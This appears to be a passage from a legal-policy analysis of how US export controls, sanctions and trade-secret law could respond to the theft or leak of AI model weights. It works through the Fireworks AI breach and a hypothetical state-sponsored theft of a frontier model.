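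BIS could also argue that the drafters cannot have meant to let thieves cancel federal controls by publishing what they stole. This worry is serious because a group that holds a stolen model privately could post it to free its own suppliers and partners from the EAR, turning a theft into a leak, which is worse. A judge might strain to avoid rewarding this. Still, the exclusion depends on whether the information is public, not on who released it. The practical reason is that requiring licences for a file anyone can download would burden honest exporters without keeping the file from anyone else.

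Under the current text, weights that a thief posts openly probably count as published. No court has decided this under the EAR, and a cautious company would want advice from BIS before relying on the exclusion.

The Second Circuit also said that public data comes back under the ITAR if someone changes its technical content, but not if they only change its typeface or gather several public documents together. By analogy, if an American company privately retrained a leaked model, the new weights would be unpublished and the EAR would apply to them. Quantization would be less clear, because it changes nearly every number in the file but is meant to keep the model's behaviour the same.

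### The exception for gun files

BIS can change the exclusion, and has done so for guns. When Commerce took over regulation of the blueprints in January 2020, it added a paragraph that keeps certain gun files subject to the EAR even after someone posts them online. It covers electronic files that are ready to load into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to produce a complete firearm or its frame or receiver, the part that holds the firing mechanism. Another paragraph keeps some published encryption software subject to the EAR unless the matching source code meets separate conditions.

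The gun exception would be a good model for weights. It applies regardless of who posted the file or why, so BIS would not have to prove a theft. It also covers only files that do something dangerous with little further work, not articles about guns. An equivalent paragraph could cover weights that are ready to load and meet a stated capability test, and exclude research papers and descriptions of a model's architecture. BIS could issue it without first taking public comment, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule.

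Such a rule would have to deal with models that developers publish deliberately. Applying it to all published weights above some level of ability would make it a control on open-weight AI and do much more harm to research and business. If it applied only to weights released without the developer's permission, ordinary users would need to know where a file came from. BIS could solve much of that problem by naming the leaked model in the rule.

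BIS would still have to decide which exports of the weights need a licence. Once it did, an American website could not lawfully offer them to visitors in the restricted countries, and would probably delete them rather than check every visitor's location. Foreign websites and torrent users would have much less reason to obey. The restrictions would help most in the first hours after the weights appear online, when a few large hosts may hold most of the easily found copies.

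### Whether weights are speech

A host that received such an order could argue that it violates the First Amendment, and the outcome would depend largely on the standard the court applied. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Under intermediate scrutiny, the restriction must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and must not burden much more speech than necessary. If weights are not speech, the First Amendment hardly limits the government.

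The argument that model weights are not speech begins with how developers make them. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a 2024 Lawfare article about a California bill, points out that no human writes the weights and no human can read them. Even leading researchers needed months and a great deal of computing power to begin to interpret a medium-sized model. A person who shares the file is therefore not conveying a message that the recipient could understand. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) similarly contrasts weights, which work mainly as instructions for a machine, with source code, which people use to express ideas to each other.

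If nobody writes the weights, as this argument holds, developers would find it very hard to defend the claim of authorship behind a copyright notice. A company that told a court it wrote its model could be contradicting the government's position in another case.

Others think the comparison with machine instructions overlooks what a language model is for. Another Lawfare essay argues that such models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to count as "pure speech", protected by strict scrutiny. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that what an AI system writes is speech, and that treating it as conduct would let the government decide what answers AI may give. His argument is about outputs but can extend to weights. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink because it burdened newspapers, even though ink itself expresses nothing.

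The first Lawfare essay makes a good argument that the First Amendment protects tools for expression less strongly than expression itself. It accepts that a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government would be unconstitutional. A rule aimed at a model's ability to help build weapons restricts the tool for a reason other than suppressing criticism.

The Third Circuit's 2026 decision helps the government more. Defense Distributed had argued that all computer code is protected speech. The judges held that code can be speech but purely functional code is not. Anyone claiming protection must show how the code is expressive as it is used in their case. The judges asked what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and why, and what the code communicates. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not answer these questions, so the court never decided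 whether gun files are speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) nevertheless described the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of protecting their code.

Someone who posted stolen weights on a file-sharing network with no comment would have a weak case under this test, because the only evident purpose is to let other people run the model. A researcher who published weights with a paper, so that colleagues could check the paper's claims, would have a much stronger case. Identical files can therefore be treated differently, which is sensible for protecting free speech but inconvenient for an agency that wants one rule for everybody.

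That decision may not last. Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code is covered automatically or needs some further sign of expressiveness. *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in September the Court told New Jersey to respond by October 26. A single justice can ask for a response, so the request does not mean the Court will take the case. Even if the Court took it and adopted the Sixth Circuit's broader approach, courts could still treat weights differently from source code because people cannot read them.

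A court could find that weights are speech and still uphold export controls on them. In 2001 the Second Circuit considered a website that had posted DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, as both source code and object code. The court presumed that programmers could communicate ideas through both forms, but it upheld the law against distributing the program because the law was aimed at what the code made a computer do. This is the most useful precedent for a control on leaked weights, because the file was already online and the judges were more willing to treat object code as speech than most courts would be to treat weights that way.

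The theft of the file matters less than one might expect. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected people who disclosed an illegally recorded telephone call that they had not recorded themselves. A website that had no part in the theft of a model would rely on that case, though the thief could not. The analogy is weak, however. The call concerned a teachers' union's negotiations, a matter of public debate, and the Third Circuit stressed that the recording was passed on to let people know what the speakers had said. Passing on weights lets people run a model.

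The government's legal position also weakens over time as information spreads. In 1979 it won an order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on hydrogen bomb design, but dropped the case six months later after a newspaper printed similar information. A restriction must serve its purpose to survive intermediate scrutiny. An order to take down one of five copies plainly does, but an order to take down one of 50,000 is harder to defend.

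### Licensing with speech protections

Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is a sound way to manage the legal risk of acting before the courts settle the question. A system with those protections may survive if courts later decide that weights are speech, and the government will have lost little by including them if courts decide the opposite.

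The Supreme Court set out the classic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, and to keep a film off the screen it must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. The court must also rule promptly. Ordinary export licensing falls well short of these protections. BIS can take up to 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the President, and the exporter has little chance of judicial review. In the gun case, the State Department took about two years to tell Defense Distributed which of its files needed a licence.

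Fast deadlines and court hearings seem unlikely to hamper officials much in an emergency over leaked weights. BIS could order a host to suspend access at once and then defend the order before a judge within days, while other hosts complied. A delay of months would not help BIS anyway, because by then the file will have spread as far as people want it to. The greater difficulty is that a licensing system works on people who apply for licences. It could govern a developer deciding whether to publish a model, or a website deciding whether to keep one, but the person who starts the torrent will not apply.

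## The first days after a model is stolen abroad, worked through

Commerce officials cannot act on a theft until someone notices it. In October 2026 intruders broke into Fireworks AI, an American company that trains and runs AI models for other businesses. Fireworks did not disclose until November that the intruders had reached some customers' model weights. BIS can give some legal notices by telephone, so a delay like that could easily last longer than the first legal steps after it.

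### What Fireworks AI knew, and when

Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, including the software companies Notion and Cursor. On October 6 it found somebody using its internal credentials without permission. It began telling customers the next day, and in its first disclosure it reported no sign that anyone had accessed their models or datasets, according to 林 (2026) in *警惕AI資安風險*.

On October 23 attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day they used the provider "to reach Fireworks development machines and then run an unauthorized workload", according to a company notice quoted in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Fireworks detected this intrusion the same day, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026).

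Fireworks updated its notice on November 9 to say that the intruders had also reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Secrets here are passwords and digital keys. The article connects this finding to the first intrusion. If that is right, the company publicly confirmed that the break-in involved models 34 days after discovering it.

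The meaning of "incomplete models" is unclear. 林 describes incomplete weights, while 杨 describes unfinished ones. A file with missing pieces may not run, but a model saved partway through training usually runs, and a thief can continue training it.

Notion, a Fireworks customer, gives a dated account in *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). On November 2 Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. On November 6 it warned that they might have reached customers' data too. On November 8 it confirmed the final dataset, which included transcripts of chats with Notion's AI. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the attacker also used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data at Uber, another customer, without setting off Uber's alerts. A thief who copies weights with an engineer's real password may be just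 as hard to notice.

Fireworks blames financially motivated criminals, and there is no sign that the weights they reached were dangerous. A developer of the most capable models ought to watch its weights more closely than Fireworks watched its customers' files, but an intelligence service has more reason than a criminal gang to stay hidden. The first notice is the worrying part for officials, because if BIS had asked Fireworks in mid-October whether models were missing, Fireworks would have said there was no sign of it.

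### An invented theft

Suppose an American developer has a closed-weight, trillion-parameter model that finds and exploits software flaws better than nearly any human expert. BIS has never sent the developer a letter about it, and the developer treats the weights as EAR99. On March 2, hackers use an engineer's credentials to copy the weights to a commercial data centre in Malaysia, where a company registered in Kuala Lumpur has rented a server. The hackers work for some part of the Chinese state, but nobody outside the group knows which. The developer discovers the copying 34 days later, on April 5, and calls the FBI and BIS the same day.

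At 22 hours a copy, the group could have sent out about 35 more copies in those 34 days, one after another, over a single ordinary connection, so BIS has to plan for copies it does not know about.

The table sets out what Commerce could use and the earliest realistic time for each measure.

| Measure | Who acts | Finding needed | Whom it binds | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter to the developer (day one) | A BIS deputy assistant secretary, or the Commerce Secretary, as in June 2026 | A risk of military-intelligence use, or grounds for an interim control on an emerging technology | The developer | Every stolen copy |
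| Notice to US cloud and hosting firms (day one) | A BIS deputy assistant secretary | Their services could support military intelligence or certain weapons programmes | The US firms that receive it | Foreign hosts |
| General Prohibition 10 (no order needed) | Nobody | None by BIS, but the person must know of an export violation | Anyone handling the item | Thefts that broke no export rule |
| Temporary denial order (week one) | An assistant secretary of Commerce | An imminent export violation | Anyone dealing with the named party in items subject to the EAR | Parties BIS cannot name |
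| 0Y521 classification (week one at best) | BIS, once State and Defense agree | A significant military or intelligence advantage, or a foreign policy reason | Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers the weights | Copies that stay where they are |
| Entity List addition (month one at best) | The End-User Review Committee, by majority | Reasonable cause to believe the party poses a significant risk | Suppliers of the listed party | The weights and chips it already has |

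### The calls BIS could make on the first afternoon

A letter to the developer would be the easiest to send and probably the least useful, because the developer was not planning to send the weights abroad. At best, it might help prevent a second theft.

BIS could do more by contacting American cloud and hosting companies. It held for years that renting out a server is not an export, but its restrictions on US persons also cover services. The eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* requires a licence for "any contract, service, or employment" that a US person knows may assist certain weapons programmes or military-intelligence organisations in China, Russia and several other countries. Its examples include storing, servicing and financing.

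BIS can also tell a company individually that it needs a licence because its work could involve this kind of support. The Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration must give the notice or direct someone else to. The notice can be oral if a signed letter follows within two working days, so an American host could get a call on the afternoon of April 5. If the host then applied for a licence to serve a military-intelligence customer, BIS would review the application under a presumption of denial.

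The notice would not bind the data centre in Malaysia, because a separate Malaysian company is not a US person even if an American company owns it. US persons are American citizens, permanent residents, people with protected status, anyone in the United States, and companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches. An American engineer on the data centre's staff is therefore a US person, and would have to stop working for the customer after learning the customer's identity.

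Among foreign intelligence services, the restriction also covers only military ones. China's Ministry of State Security is a civilian agency, and American prosecutors have repeatedly charged contractors with hacking on its behalf. BIS chose the narrower scope in its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) because ECRA then mentioned only foreign military intelligence services. Congress later added security and other intelligence services to the statute. BIS proposed to use the wider power in its *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), but as of August 2026 the regulation still covered only military intelligence.

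In the hypothetical theft, an American company that knowingly hosts the hackers needs a licence if they work for the Chinese army's intelligence staff. It may not need one if they work for the Ministry of State Security, even though the model is equally dangerous whichever agency has it.

### A temporary denial order

An order against the Kuala Lumpur company would bind many more people than a letter. Under eCFR's *§ 766.24 Temporary denials*, BIS asks the Assistant Secretary to issue the order, and the target gets no hearing first. The order lasts up to 180 days, and the Assistant Secretary can renew it for the same period, or for up to a year if there is a pattern of repeated violations. BIS's General Prohibition 4 forbids anyone to do what the order bars, including some transfers within a single foreign country.

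The usual terms of a BIS order forbid others to send the named party any item subject to the EAR or to help it get one from the United States. They also forbid servicing American items the party already has, where servicing means installing, maintaining, repairing, modifying or testing them. Unpublished American weights are such items, so a data centre that loaded the model onto new machines for the Kuala Lumpur company would break the order, even if the theft had broken no export rule. A data centre that only kept the disks running could argue that it had not serviced anything.

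BIS has to show that the order is necessary to prevent an "imminent violation". The definition is broad: a violation can be imminent "either in time or in degree of likelihood". BIS can rely on a past violation if it was significant, deliberate, covert or likely to happen again, and does not need to know when the next one will occur. Copying weights with a stolen password is deliberate and covert, but it counts only if it violated export law, which it may not have if the weights were EAR99. BIS would have a much stronger case if investigators found the same group smuggling chips.

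The target can appeal to an administrative law judge, who has ten working days to recommend a decision. The Under Secretary who runs BIS then has five working days to make it. The order stays in force during the appeal, which can take about three weeks. That is a long time for a small hosting company that BIS has named by mistake, but the company is still far better off than Fujian Jinhua is on the Entity List. The appeal is not fully independent, because BIS is also the agency that asked for the order.

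BIS has a less conspicuous option against the data centre itself. eCFR's *§ 764.6 Protective administrative measures* allows BIS to revise, suspend or revoke export licences and licence exceptions. Since November 2026, sending advanced chips to Malaysia has generally required a licence, regardless of who uses them. Suspending a licence would not turn off the eight chips a customer is already renting, but if the data centre is waiting for 2,000 more under such a licence, the threat of suspension may persuade it to drop that customer.

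### When the theft breaks no export rule

General Prohibition 10 seems to suit a stolen model. It forbids anyone to sell, buy, move, finance, store or use an item subject to the EAR while knowing that an export violation involving it has occurred, is about to occur or is intended. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not have to issue an order first. The prohibition also covers foreigners. BIS's *§ 764.7 Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported*, which deals with goods in Libya, applies the same ban to everyone, "including a non-U.S. Third Party".

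BIS used General Prohibition 10 conspicuously in March 2022. After Russia invaded Ukraine, BIS required a licence to fly American aircraft into Russia, then published a list of about 100 that had apparently gone there without one. It warned that refuelling or repairing any of them, anywhere, could violate the prohibition. A similar notice could identify a stolen model by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, so that hosts could search their disks for it. The thieves could defeat the search by encrypting the file or by altering a single weight, which changes the hash.

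General Prohibition 10 applies only if there has been a violation of the EAR, ECRA, or an order or licence under them. Computer hacking and trade-secret theft do not count, because they are crimes under other statutes. The hackers needed a licence on March 2 only if the developer would have needed one to send the same file to the same people. The developer would not have needed one to send EAR99 weights to an ordinary customer in Malaysia, so the prohibition does not apply. A data centre manager who knew what the file was and how it had got there could go on storing it without breaking American export law.

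This is the gap that matters most in the first week. The controls on end users and end uses fill it only for some thieves:

| Who is behind the hackers | Licence needed on March 2? | Could General Prohibition 10 cover the host? |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese army's intelligence staff | Yes | Yes, if the host knows |
| The Ministry of State Security | Probably not | Probably not |
| A company already on the Entity List | Usually | Yes, if the host knows |
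| A criminal gang, unlisted | No | No |
| A group designing a biological weapon | Yes | Yes, if the host knows |

The hackers know whom they work for, and that knowledge is enough to make the copying a violation in the first row. The host, however, must know that a violation has occurred, and whether one has depends here on which Chinese agency is paying its customer. Investigators can take months to tell one hacking group from another. If BIS writes to the host on April 6 with an accusation but can't say whether the group is military or civilian, the host can reasonably answer that it still doesn't know of a violation.

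U.S. export controls also have no general catch-all for cyberattacks like the ones for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which is a problem when a model's main danger is hacking.

ECCN 4D004, an existing entry on the control list, might help. It covers software "specially designed" or modified to generate, control or deliver intrusion software, which is roughly software that gets past a computer's protections to extract data or take control. A general-purpose model that also writes exploits is probably not covered. A version that the developer had retrained for hacking might be, in which case exporting it to Malaysia could have required a licence. BIS's licence exception for cybersecurity work does not apply if the exporter knows that the recipient will break into computers without permission. If BIS thinks the entry covers some models, it should tell developers before a theft, because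 a host can hardly know that a violation has occurred if nobody has classified the model.

### Classifying the weights after they have gone

BIS could try to fix the problem with a temporary 0Y521 classification, which controls an item while BIS decides whether it needs a permanent entry. State and Defense must agree, and the item must either give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or warrant control for foreign policy reasons. A model that outperforms expert hackers would easily pass the advantage test. The classification lapses after a year unless BIS renews it or moves the item to a permanent entry.

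BIS has already used the series for AI. In January 2020 it controlled software that trains neural networks to pick out objects in satellite images and similar data. The control took effect on the day of publication, before BIS had taken any public comments, and required a licence for every country except Canada. BIS described the software narrowly, by what it did and how the user trained it, so most image-recognition programs were not affected. For a stolen model, BIS could write an even narrower control that names the weights.

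Suppose BIS classifies the model by April 12, a week after the developer's call, which is optimistic for a rule that three departments have to approve. The copy that reached Malaysia on March 2 does not become an illegal export, because nobody needed a licence that day. Running it on the same server for the same people isn't an export either. The classification affects only later transfers of the weights.

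On April 15 the group sends a copy to Thailand. That is an unlicensed reexport, and a Thai host that knows about it can no longer lawfully store the file. On April 20 the Kuala Lumpur company gives another copy to a firm across town, which is an unlicensed in-country transfer. Similarly, under BIS's rule on software licence keys, if an item needed no licence when it left, a requirement imposed later applies to "subsequent exports, reexports, or transfers (in-country)". That rule concerns licence keys and the products they unlock, but there is no obvious reason to treat weights differently.

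It is harder to say whether the April 15 violation affects the original copy in Malaysia. General Prohibition 10 requires a violation "in connection with the item". That phrase caused no trouble with the aircraft in 2022, because there is only one of each. BIS could argue that all copies of the weights are the same item, and the Malaysian host could answer that nobody had done anything unlawful with the copy it holds. The prohibition's text does not settle the point.

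BIS's better argument is that the prohibition also covers intended violations. A state-backed group presumably stole the model to pass it on, and after April 12 nearly every handover would need a licence. If BIS told the data centre that its customer was about to move the file, the data centre would have some reason to think that continuing to store it was unlawful. The later classification would then have some of the effect of an earlier one. But BIS would need evidence of the group's plans, and the argument would not cover a group that intended only to run the model where it was.

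BIS would also have to word its letter carefully, because General Prohibition 10 covers disposing of an item as well as storing it. The drafters probably meant selling or giving away goods, but deletion is a kind of disposal, and a nervous lawyer might advise the data centre not to touch the file. Investigators may also want a copy preserved as evidence. The letter should therefore state whether the host may delete the file or keep a copy. Otherwise, the host could leave the file in place for a week while it waits for an answer.

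The classification would require the developer to get licences for its own servers outside the United States and Canada, and for many foreign engineers, just when it most needs their help. BIS could avoid this by exempting the developer's staff and existing sites in the rule itself.

### Encrypted copies and their keys

The result changes if the hackers took the weights in encrypted form, because moving or storing an end-to-end encrypted file outside the arms-embargoed countries is generally not an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the encryption to meet the federal standard FIPS 140-2 or be at least as effective, and the owner cannot give an outside party the means to decrypt the file.

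Suppose the hackers copy only the encrypted file on March 2. The developer discovers this on April 5, BIS classifies the weights on April 12, and a bribed engineer sends the hackers the key on April 20. They cannot run the model before April 20. Using the key releases the contents to them, and by then a release to them needs a licence. They therefore commit a violation involving the copy in Malaysia, and General Prohibition 10 applies to a host that knows about the violation.

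The engineer is liable too, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *§ 734.19 Transfer of access information* requires the same kind of authorisation for knowingly handing over the key as for sending the weights. If the engineer had sent the key on March 3, before BIS had classified anything, there might have been no export violation.

A late classification works best when the thieves don't yet have the key. A developer that loses an encrypted file should call BIS at once, even if it is confident the key is safe. Changing its keys would protect only its own copies, because the old key still opens the stolen one.

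Thieves can use the encryption rule as well. After April 12 the group could encrypt the weights itself and move them between servers in, say, Thailand and Brazil. On a plain reading, the move would not be a reexport until somebody decrypted the files. BIS wrote the exemption so that honest companies could use foreign cloud storage, and it might argue that a thief's copy does not qualify. But the conditions concern how the file is protected and where it goes, not who owns it.

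Encryption also makes it hard to show what a host knows. BIS may have to give the host the customer's name, the date of the upload and the file size before the host can act.

### Month one and the Entity List

By early May the End-User Review Committee could have listed the Kuala Lumpur company, if its members wanted to move quickly. The cases of DeepSeek and Megaspeed suggest they might not, especially if listing meant publicly accusing a Chinese state agency.

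Unlike a temporary denial order, a listing does not depend on an export violation. If a civilian agency steals EAR99 weights, a listing may be the only measure against the thieves that Commerce could clearly justify. It is also the slowest measure in the table.

After the listing, the Malaysian data centre might well close the company's account to protect its own supply of chips, though the listing would not strictly require it to.

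### If the thieves post the weights

If the group posts the weights on a public website on April 10, five days after the developer's call, they probably count as published and are no longer subject to the EAR. The 0Y521 rule of April 12 would then control nothing unless BIS also amended its exclusion for published items, as it did for gun files. A denial order or an Entity List entry could still limit the group's supply of chips and other American products.

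The restrictions on US persons still apply after the model is posted online. They expressly cover sending items that are not subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another for a forbidden user, or helping someone else to do so. BIS has also made clear that its exclusion for published information limits only a separate set of chipmaking rules, not the general ban on support. An American consultant who helped Chinese military intelligence install the leaked model would therefore need a licence, even though anyone could download the file. An American who shared the torrent with strangers would normally not need one unless they knew that such an organisation was among them.

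The thieves might post an encrypted file and sell the key. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers did something similar with hacking tools taken from the National Security Agency. It posted an encrypted archive, tried to auction the password, and gave the password away the following April. With weights, thousands of people might hold the file without being able to run the model. The weights would probably still be unpublished, and BIS would have until the key came out to classify them. Once BIS had done so, a private sale of the key would need a licence. If somebody posted the key openly, the weights would be as public as in any other leak.

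### Sanctions and trade-secret law

Treasury and State can impose sanctions whether or not anyone exported anything. In February 2026 they sanctioned Operation Zero, a Russian company that buys and sells exploits, which are methods of breaking into software. Peter Williams, an executive at a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris, had stolen at least eight sensitive hacking tools from his employer and sold them to Operation Zero for about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency. Treasury froze any assets that Operation Zero and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, had under US jurisdiction, and barred US persons from dealing with either of them. The government relied on an executive order about malicious cyber activity and, for the first time, on the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which allows sanctions for serious thefts of trade secrets.

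Sanctions would avoid several of BIS's difficulties in the Malaysian theft. Sanctions cover services, so an American company could not rent the group a server, process its payments or write software for it. Treasury would not have to classify the weights or show that the hackers serve the military. Blocking extends automatically to companies at least half owned by people on the sanctions list, while Commerce's similar rule for the Entity List is suspended. A foreign data centre might take sanctions more seriously than an export notice, because it needs access to dollar banking and could face sanctions itself for helping the group.

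Sanctions have limits too. Treasury must know whom to name, and a loose group with a new shell company is as hard for Treasury to identify as it is for BIS. Emergency-powers sanctions also exempt "informational materials", the exemption that Legion LegalTech invoked against the Anthropic order. Treasury would therefore be safer banning the rental of servers than the sharing of a published file. The Operation Zero action was also slow. Williams began selling tools in 2022 and pleaded guilty in October 2025. The sanctions followed four months later and could not recover the tools he had sold.

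The prosecutors in that case charged Williams with stealing trade secrets and did not need to prove an export violation. Trade secret theft is probably the simplest charge for stolen weights as well. The government has to show that the developer took reasonable steps to keep the weights secret and that the secrecy made them valuable, and both should be easy to show for a closed-weight model. The maximum sentence is 10 years in prison for an ordinary theft and 15 for one meant to benefit a foreign government. The law covers foreigners acting abroad if an act that furthered the crime took place in the United States, and copying a file from a server in Oregon should be enough.

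Trade-secret law also lets a developer, in extraordinary circumstances, ask a federal judge to order the seizure of property without warning the other side, to stop a secret from spreading. Such an order could work very well if the hackers had first copied the weights to a rented server in Virginia. It does not extend to Kuala Lumpur, where American investigators would have to ask the Malaysian authorities for help. The two countries have a treaty for such requests, but formal requests often take months.

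Williams, who had worked in the United States and pleaded guilty in an American court, received a sentence of just over seven years. Zelenyuk, who bought the tools, was in Russia, and the government could do little more than put his name on a list.
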